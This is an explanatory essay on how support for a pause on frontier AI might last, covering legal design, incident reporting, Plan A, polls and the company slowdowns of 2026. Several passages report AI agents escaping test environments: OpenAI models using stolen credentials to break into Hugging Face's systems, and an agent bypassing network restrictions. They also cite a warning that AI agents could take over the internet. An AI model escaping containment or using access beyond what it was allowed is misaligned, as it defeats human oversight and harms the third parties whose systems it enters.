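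### Review dates and expiry dates

A law can expire on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, or continue unless they repeal it after a scheduled review. Suppose a president and two chambers of a legislature must all agree to any change, and each independently has a 70 per cent chance of wanting to keep a pause. If the law expires by default, it survives only if all three want to keep it, a chance of 34 per cent (0.7³). If it continues by default, it ends only if all three want to end it, so its chance of surviving is about 97 per cent (1 − 0.3³). Real politicians influence one another, which would narrow the gap, but whenever they disagree, the default still takes effect.

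In 1994, for example, the US Congress banned certain semi-automatic rifles for ten years. When the ban was due to expire in September 2004, polls showed that about two-thirds of Americans wanted to keep it, but Congress let it lapse without a final vote on renewal. The offshore drilling ban is a partial counterexample, since Congress renewed it every year for 26 years, though mostly while oil was cheap.

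Treaties can end in the same way. New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, ran for ten years and could be extended once, by up to five. It expired on 5 February 2026 after President Trump did not take up a proposal from Vladimir Putin, according to the Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START* (2026). Messmer points out in *Avoiding a new nuclear arms race* (2026) that this left the two countries without agreed limits on these weapons for the first time in more than fifty years. A treaty without an end date is harder to leave. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms-control experts, notes that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty shaped American missile defence policy for more than two decades before the United States withdrew.

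A review date therefore protects a pause better than an expiry date, as long as someone carries out the review. The EU's 2001 law on genetically modified organisms required the Commission to report on how the law was working, but Verfassungsblog says it failed to do so. The Montreal Protocol did better with its requirement that expert panels assess the science at least every four years. Members can then vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten or relax the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, without approval from every national parliament.

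### Publishing incidents and near misses

During a pause with few alarming events, regular reports of AI systems behaving dangerously could remind people of the risk. Flood insurance gives some reason to hope this would work, since homeowners kept their policies longer after an advertising campaign began, and those who had made a small claim also kept theirs longer. Reports can keep arriving even when disasters are rare, as they do in aviation. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have sent confidential reports of errors and close calls to NASA, which removes names and publishes many of the reports.

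AI companies may accept something similar. According to *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for national rules drew on laws in California, New York and Illinois and included the detection and reporting of critical safety incidents. But reports sent only to a regulator would not remind the public of the risks.

Publication may also fail to alarm people. In the near-miss experiments, people who had escaped harm by luck often felt safer, so a report should include what would have happened if one more safeguard had failed. A company has a motive to leave that out, and might stop looking for incidents if each one prolonged restrictions on its business. Pilots report candidly to NASA partly because it does not regulate them. If most reports describe trivial faults, readers will soon stop paying attention.

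### Keeping AI useful during a slowdown

The fullest attempt to keep benefits coming is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *Plan A* presents its recommendation as a story about the coming years. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that the plan would spread AI development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026).

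Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A's text, explains the proposal in *Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026). The United States and China would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. Companies would keep training models and selling them to businesses, but only up to a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same rate. In the mid-2030s, the governments would stop raising the ceiling at about the level of the most brilliant humans and spend roughly ten years using those models to work out how to make more powerful ones safe.

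People would see large benefits long before the work was finished. In the story, AI causes very fast economic growth, and the government pays every American a yearly dividend, starting at $25,000 in 2033. Alexander expects cancer cures by 2035. The dividend might be politically shrewd, since Healy and Malhotra found that voters reward politicians for money they receive personally. But because it would come from AI growth, voters might also reward a politician who promised to raise the ceiling faster.

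The plan allows so much progress partly to keep the deal from collapsing. Alexander considers collapse the biggest risk of going too slowly, and cites New START and the nuclear agreement with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years. Even with these provisions, one author estimates a 50 per cent chance that an international slowdown would break down or seriously weaken within ten years.

The plan also makes a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. Countries would keep building data centres during the slowdown, so if the deal collapsed they could race with far more compute than before. The plan includes ways to destroy the extra chips, but a government in a crisis might refuse to destroy its most valuable machines. Mass unemployment could also turn people against the deal, since only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036 in the story.

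A simpler version is to allow existing models and stop new ones. A commenter on the launch post who wanted a blanket ban on new models was content to let companies keep offering those already in wide use. This would remove the most obvious grievance against a pause, with little loss of safety if those models are harmless, but it would not help patients waiting for better models.

### Independent bodies with fixed terms

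A government can give decisions about a pause to unelected officials whom it cannot easily dismiss. Many countries do this with interest rates, because politicians are tempted to cut them before an election. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers reported in 1993 that rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation and no worse growth. They were comparing 16 countries, so something else, such as a public that hated inflation, could have produced both the independence and the low inflation.

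An AI regulator whose members served staggered terms of, say, eight years could outlast a change in public mood or government. Its staff would know the subject, and their careers and reputations would depend on doing the job well. But a central bank can point to inflation, which people see in their shopping bills, while an AI regulator that succeeded would have nothing comparable to show.

Fixed terms offer limited protection against a determined government. In 2025 President Trump dismissed the Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission and a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before their terms ended. A legislature can also cut an agency's budget or abolish the agency, as Congress abolished the airline board. And officials can fail to use their powers, as the supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank did.

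### Warnings that fail

Supporters of a pause who instead try to keep people frightened with alarming predictions would lose credibility if those predictions failed. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. The famines that did occur killed far fewer people, and critics still quote his prediction to dismiss other environmental warnings.

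People seem to take less care after false alarms, and tornado data are better evidence of this than anecdotes. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared parts of the United States where forecasters had issued many false tornado alarms with parts where they had issued few. They estimated in 2009 that a typical difference in the false-alarm rate (one standard deviation) raised expected deaths from a tornado by 12 to 29 per cent.

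Forecasters can reduce the damage from false alarms by saying how uncertain they are. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn asked people to use a series of forecasts to decide whether to treat roads against ice. False alarms made people somewhat less willing to follow advice, but adding the probability of freezing improved their decisions and trust more than reducing false alarms did.

AI warnings are harder to score, especially during a pause. Kokotajlo's median forecast is that AI will take over all AI research by the end of 2028. If governments impose a pause in 2027 and that date passes without a takeover of AI research, opponents will probably count the forecast as a failure, even though this won't show what would have happened without a pause. Campaigners who want to be believed in the fifth year of a pause should say from the beginning that their forecasts assume no pause, and name evidence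 that would change their minds. They may lose some support at the start, because "a 10 per cent chance" is a weaker slogan than "we will all die".

### When the danger really is small

The methods that keep a pause in place after alarm fades can also keep it in place when there is good evidence against it. Verfassungsblog argues that Europe regulated gene-edited plants more heavily than their risks justified. In 1992 the European consumers' organisation suggested that the Community could introduce a quicker procedure once experience showed that some products did not need a full assessment. Europe took 34 years to do so. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2022 that closing nuclear reactors had cost Germany billions of euros a year, mostly because fossil-fuel plants ran more and their pollution killed people.

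If frontier AI turned out to be safe, a pause that was hard to repeal could needlessly delay cures for years. Supporters can reply that an unnecessary pause is the lesser mistake, because a government can end it late but cannot undo a catastrophe. That reply offers little to people who die during the delay, and although it justifies demanding strong evidence of safety before lifting a pause, it does not justify ignoring that evidence.

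A pause could be designed to respond faster to research than to public opinion. Legislators could keep the law in force by default, but require an independent panel to publish a judgement every two years on whether the test for lifting it had been met. If the panel found that it had, the restrictions would loosen in stages unless legislators voted to keep them in place. Companies would then have a reason to pay for safety research, because good results would help end the pause sooner. They would also have a reason to influence who sat on the panel, and a long public argument over its membership might keep people as interested as an accident would.

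## What AI opinion and company behaviour have shown since 2023

No government has imposed a binding pause on frontier AI development, so nobody has seen how well support for one lasts. But since 2023, political and business leaders have become alarmed about AI, turned to other concerns and become alarmed again, while pollsters have kept surveying the public about it. In 2026, two leading companies also slowed some of their own work for weeks at a time.

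### How leaders' alarm rose, fell and returned

OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable public model of its day, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking companies not to train models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their companies continued to train larger models, and in July Musk launched his own AI company.

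Amodei now says that a pause "made little sense back then" because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

Governments responded to the alarm with a summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration there that focused heavily on safety, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to test new models.

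By the Paris summit in February 2025, the mood had changed. Vice President JD Vance told delegates that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety. Within days of the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science office, recalled Vance's speech with approval in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), describing it as an effort to refocus the conversation. The declaration from that summit, held in New Delhi, favoured voluntary measures led by industry and policies that enable innovation.

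Leaders' interest in safety had therefore dropped sharply within 15 months of Bletchley. Neither resentment of lost benefits nor the preparedness paradox can explain the drop, because nobody had given up any benefits and no pause had been in force that could have hidden the danger. Leaders had heard dramatic warnings, no disaster had followed, and AI had become more useful and profitable. Rivalry mattered too, since the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model three weeks before the Paris summit.

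The change of American president explains part of the shift, but probably not all of it. France had the same president throughout, and it had planned the Paris summit as an "action" summit, with jobs and innovation on the agenda, before Donald Trump won the election.

If leaders can lose interest this quickly without a pause, some of the support lost during a pause would have been lost anyway. If support fell in the second year of a pause, observers could not assume that the pause had caused it.

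Alarm returned in the summer of 2026. In July, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Nolan reported that Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

Amodei admitted that the break-in was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the financial damage was small. But he argued that a group of AI agents with similar motives and greater abilities could have caused a catastrophe, and he feared that such a group might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. In terms of the near-miss experiments, he saw the break-in as a disaster that almost happened, while someone else might see it as one that the safeguards contained.

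The break-in gave people an example that was easy to remember, but it was only one cause of the new alarm. Amodei also wanted to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, and Anthropic had already published a warning about that in June.

Leaders became alarmed again within weeks in 2026, after years of declining interest, and supporters of a pause could take some comfort from that. But companies had kept building stronger models until some of those models attacked another company, and a pause that worked would prevent most such attacks. The decline in interest from 2023 to 2025 is therefore a better guide to what might happen during a pause than the recovery in 2026.

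### Whether the public lost interest too

Americans became more worried about AI at about the same time as leaders did, but they stayed worried as leaders' interest fell. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked them, in the same words, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The share who were more concerned was 37 per cent in 2021 and 38 per cent in 2022. It rose to 52 per cent in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT appeared, and was 51 per cent in 2024 and 50 per cent in 2025.

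Pew's question covers every kind of worry about AI, while YouGov asked specifically about the possibility that AI would end the human race. The share of Americans who were very or somewhat concerned about this changed little, from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 43 per cent in mid-2025.

In one series of surveys, by Bentley University and Gallup, the share of people who said AI does more harm than good did fall, from 40 per cent in 2023 to 31 per cent in 2024. Most of the others said it does about equal amounts of each. The decline is what one would expect if people grew calmer as they got used to AI and nothing terrible happened. It does not contradict Pew's result, because someone can think AI does as much good as harm and still feel more concerned than excited.

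On balance, the public stayed worried during the years when leaders lost interest. This counts against the idea that leaders simply followed voters, and it fits the distinction between support and salience. However, no pause was in force, and steady releases of new models kept AI in the news.

### Five American polls from 2026

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects five national polls in which 55 to 77 per cent of people said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop.

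| Poll | Who answered | Answer counted | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | The use of AI is moving too quickly | 59% | 64% | 54% | 60% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | Companies should slow down (43%) or stop (12%) | 55% | 68% | 41% | 58% |
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Companies should slow down (47%) or stop (30%) until their systems' safety can be evaluated | 77% | Not published | Not published | Not published |
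| AP-NORC, 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | AI is developing too fast | 64% | 76% | 54% | No separate figure |
| The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | AI is advancing too quickly | 71% | 82% | 59% | 74% |

The two lines that differ most are from CBS News and Quinnipiac polls taken about a week apart. Both asked what AI companies should do, but Quinnipiac asked about "powerful" systems and said the slowdown or stop would last until their safety could be evaluated. With that wording, 30 per cent chose a full stop, compared with 12 per cent in the CBS poll. OpenAI announced a halt to training while Quinnipiac was still interviewing, which may explain some of the difference. Still, the gap is large, and it suggests that people are more likely to support a pause when they are told its purpose and what would end it. If so, a pause with a stated test for ending it would start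 with more support than one without.

Differences in wording also make it hard to tell how much the Hugging Face break-in changed public opinion. Fox News is the only one of the five that polled before the break-in, and it asked about the "use" of AI, while the autumn polls asked about its development or progress. But 59 per cent of people in its January poll already thought AI was moving too quickly, so most of the unease did not depend on the break-in.

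Democrats and Republicans were further apart in the autumn than in January on whether AI was moving too quickly. In Fox's January poll, 64 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans said it was, a gap of 10 points. In the autumn, the gap was 22 points in the AP-NORC poll, 23 in The Economist's and 27 in the CBS poll. The AP-NORC figure for Democrats was 76 per cent, while the figure for Republicans was still 54 per cent.

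The questions differed, so this is only suggestive, but it is consistent with Republicans following President Trump, who rejected a slowdown in September. By then, Democratic candidates were attacking his resistance to regulation. A partisan split would make support for a pause depend more on who held office, so it might drop suddenly after an election, without the slow decline seen in the flood insurance studies.

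In the September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, more than half of Americans wanted AI to slow down, despite optimism about scientific advances. The poll also found fear for jobs, and most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. People had not yet had to give anything up, though, and hope for better medicine may matter more to someone who believes a law is blocking it.

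### How much voters care

A large majority has less political effect if its members care more about other things. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September survey of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last among 13 issues they cared about. The survey was for an organisation launched by Alex Bores, the New York politician whom AI super PACs fought over. His group would presumably have liked AI to rank higher, which makes the result more believable.

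Voters put AI last even though the issue was about as prominent as it had ever been. In the same month, Amodei called for a slowdown and OpenAI employees were resigning.

Polls that ask voters to choose from a list of issues can understate how much AI matters to them, because some of what they dislike about it falls under other issues. A voter who fears losing a job to AI may choose "the economy", and one who lives near a data centre and has seen their electricity bill rise may choose "the cost of living". These everyday harms could keep people worried about AI for years, even without a catastrophe.

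Events in 2025 support this. That summer, while governments showed little interest in catastrophic risk, Republican leaders in Congress tried to bar states for ten years from enforcing their own AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the measure. Many of its opponents talked about protecting children online and protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices, and few needed to mention human extinction. In October, California passed a law on companion chatbots after parents blamed chatbots for their children's suicides.

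Job loss may be the concern about AI that lasts longest. In a Pew report from April 2025, 64 per cent of American adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years. In the AP-NORC poll that Labow describes, about eight in ten adults said protecting American workers should be a high priority in the government's approach to AI, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on both questions, but differed on whether AI was moving too fast. An appeal to protect workers might therefore hold a coalition together better than an appeal to slow AI down.

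But a pause on new models would do only part of what these people want. Companies could keep replacing workers with the models they already had, chatbots would still talk to lonely teenagers, and existing data centres would still use electricity. Someone who backed a pause to save their job and then lost it anyway might decide the pause had failed. Everyday harms are therefore likely to sustain demand for some kind of AI regulation, but less likely to sustain demand for a limit on training.

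### The slowdowns of 2026

By late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, had signed a public statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, such as ways to verify it. They did not ask any company to slow down at that point. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. Signing required no sacrifice from their companies, so the statement is evidence of what the signatories feared but not of how much they would give up.

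On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had "critical" cyber capabilities, the highest level in its safety rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes a wider slowdown and gives the Hugging Face break-in and the Astra finding as the main reasons. The company paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had tested its safeguards on smaller runs and gathered more evidence that the models were aligned, though it did not say how much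 evidence would be enough.

OpenAI says the new security requirements caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a Chinese business news report, adds that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected the slowdown to delay later models but not the next one. The timing was awkward because OpenAI's revenue growth of 18 per cent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, had disappointed some investors, and its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion.

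Some online commenters quoted in the same report suspected that a company could cite safety to explain a training run that was going badly, since outsiders could not tell the difference. OpenAI also had other reasons to move slowly. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that demand for Astra had left the company so short of computing power by September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. This makes the slowdown weaker evidence of how much OpenAI would sacrifice for safety, although it does not prove that the stated reasons were false.

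OpenAI paused training again on 25 September. Five days earlier, an agent looking up information in a closed test environment had bypassed network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, according to 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. An alarm went off within 15 minutes, and staff intervened soon afterwards. Yonhap's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models* (2026) notes that the company had just disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer.

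OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and said it expected to pause again as other problems emerged. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that on 23 October, four weeks after announcing the stop, the company said it had resumed training with tighter security and no internet access. It abandoned the training run in which the agent had escaped and planned to start a new one with more alignment work. ChatGPT kept running throughout, so customers had little reason to object to the pause.

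*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted time to protect the finished model from theft and improve its alignment; the delay did not follow an accident. Amodei said the company would wait longer if necessary. It had already moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work and paused some less important training, after its own models had got into outside systems during security tests.

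Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *Plan A*, thinks the delay matters much less. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the group's median estimate that the delay sets dangerous capabilities back by two to three days, though he thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

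Both could be right, because they measure different things. Six weeks is a long time for Anthropic to risk falling behind OpenAI. But its researchers kept working during the delay, so when pretraining starts they can use what they learned and make up most of the lost time. On Lifland's figures, the net loss would be two to three days out of 42, or about 5 to 7 per cent.

The same group expects limits on the research itself to have more effect. If Anthropic kept its experimental 14-day waiting period as AI took over more of its research, the median estimate is that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. With the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require, the delay would be about two months. These estimates are very uncertain, and the group favours a full pause, so it may be inclined to judge smaller measures inadequate. But the estimates come from a model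 that others can examine, while Amodei offered only a comparison with his competitors.

The public loses almost nothing from a delay of two or three days. No patient will miss a drug because of it, and nobody outside the industry would notice it without reading about it. The OpenAI stops were similar, since the products people used kept working. So the slowdowns of 2026 could not show whether visible lost benefits turn people against a pause.

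The slowdowns also give little evidence about fading fear. OpenAI resumed within weeks, while leaders were still alarmed, and gave new safeguards as the reason. It also decided for itself when it had met its condition. A company that had grown impatient could have given the same reason, so outsiders would need to see OpenAI's evidence to know whether safety or impatience had ended the stop. The slowdowns do show that leading companies will accept short delays when an accident is recent, and that they had not agreed to a longer one together. Altman raised the possibility of a longer joint delay with his staff in September, but Siddiqui notes that getting rivals to agree could be hard.

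### Why a majority did not get a slowdown

Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and Altman and Musk also said that safety needed time to catch up. President Trump rejected the idea almost at once (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). His main reason was competition with China. He also blamed "negative forces" for predicting things that he said would not happen (Duster, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*).

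On 29 September, Trump invited AI company leaders to lunch and said he would "never stifle" the technology. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives* that the industry was divided. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played down the fears that Amodei and Altman expressed.

That day the White House published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, explain that its commitments are voluntary. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they include internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, and that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments law. They concern how carefully companies work but do not limit how fast. Basu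 (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

A majority of Americans wanted AI development to slow down, and leaders of several top companies agreed, but the government still refused. No government adopted the six-month pause proposed in the open letter either, although in April 2023 the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 per cent of Americans supported it and 25 per cent opposed it.

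The polls help explain why Trump could refuse. In the CBS poll, only 41 per cent of Republicans wanted companies to slow down or stop, so he was not defying most of his own voters. Only 31 per cent of adults in the AP-NORC poll approved of how he was handling AI, but few people were likely to vote on that alone. Congress was also divided, and Garekar (2026) judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that it was unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident.

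The same government had held back particular models a few months earlier. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials became concerned about what it could do. In these cases officials acted on their own security worries without needing a public campaign, which again suggests that a pause depends more on what leaders think than on what most people tell pollsters.

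The accord may also be a small concession to public opinion. At the White House, Zuckerberg spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Audits may reassure worried voters without slowing AI development. If so, the accord could reduce demand for a pause, because people may feel that someone is dealing with the problem. Whether they would be right depends on whether the audits find real faults and companies fix them.

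### Whether attention was falling by December

Two months after the accord, leaders were still paying attention. Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, and asked for a law letting the government block dangerous training runs. Lotz reported that calls for new restrictions were building in Washington, where power was about to shift after the midterm elections. On 3 December the White House gave the six companies until the end of the month to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

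Hiscott and Hendrycks describe the launch of Team Human, a public movement for an international agreement to slow AI down. Such a movement can keep an issue on the political agenda between alarming events, because its members keep writing to politicians after news coverage fades.

These signs reflect activity among politicians, executives and campaigners and do not measure how often other people think about AI. The five polls also cannot measure a decline after the September alarm, because the last one ended on 5 October, ten days after OpenAI announced its second stop. That is too soon to expect polls to change. In the flood studies, most of the decline in insurance took years.

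Public attention to AI may never have been high enough to fall far. Voters ranked AI last of 13 issues in a month when company leaders' warnings of catastrophe were on the front pages. If that ranking is typical, a future pause would start without much public attention, so losing it could do only limited damage. The pause's survival would depend on whether the few thousand people who run governments and AI companies stayed worried, and many of them did not between 2023 and 2025.
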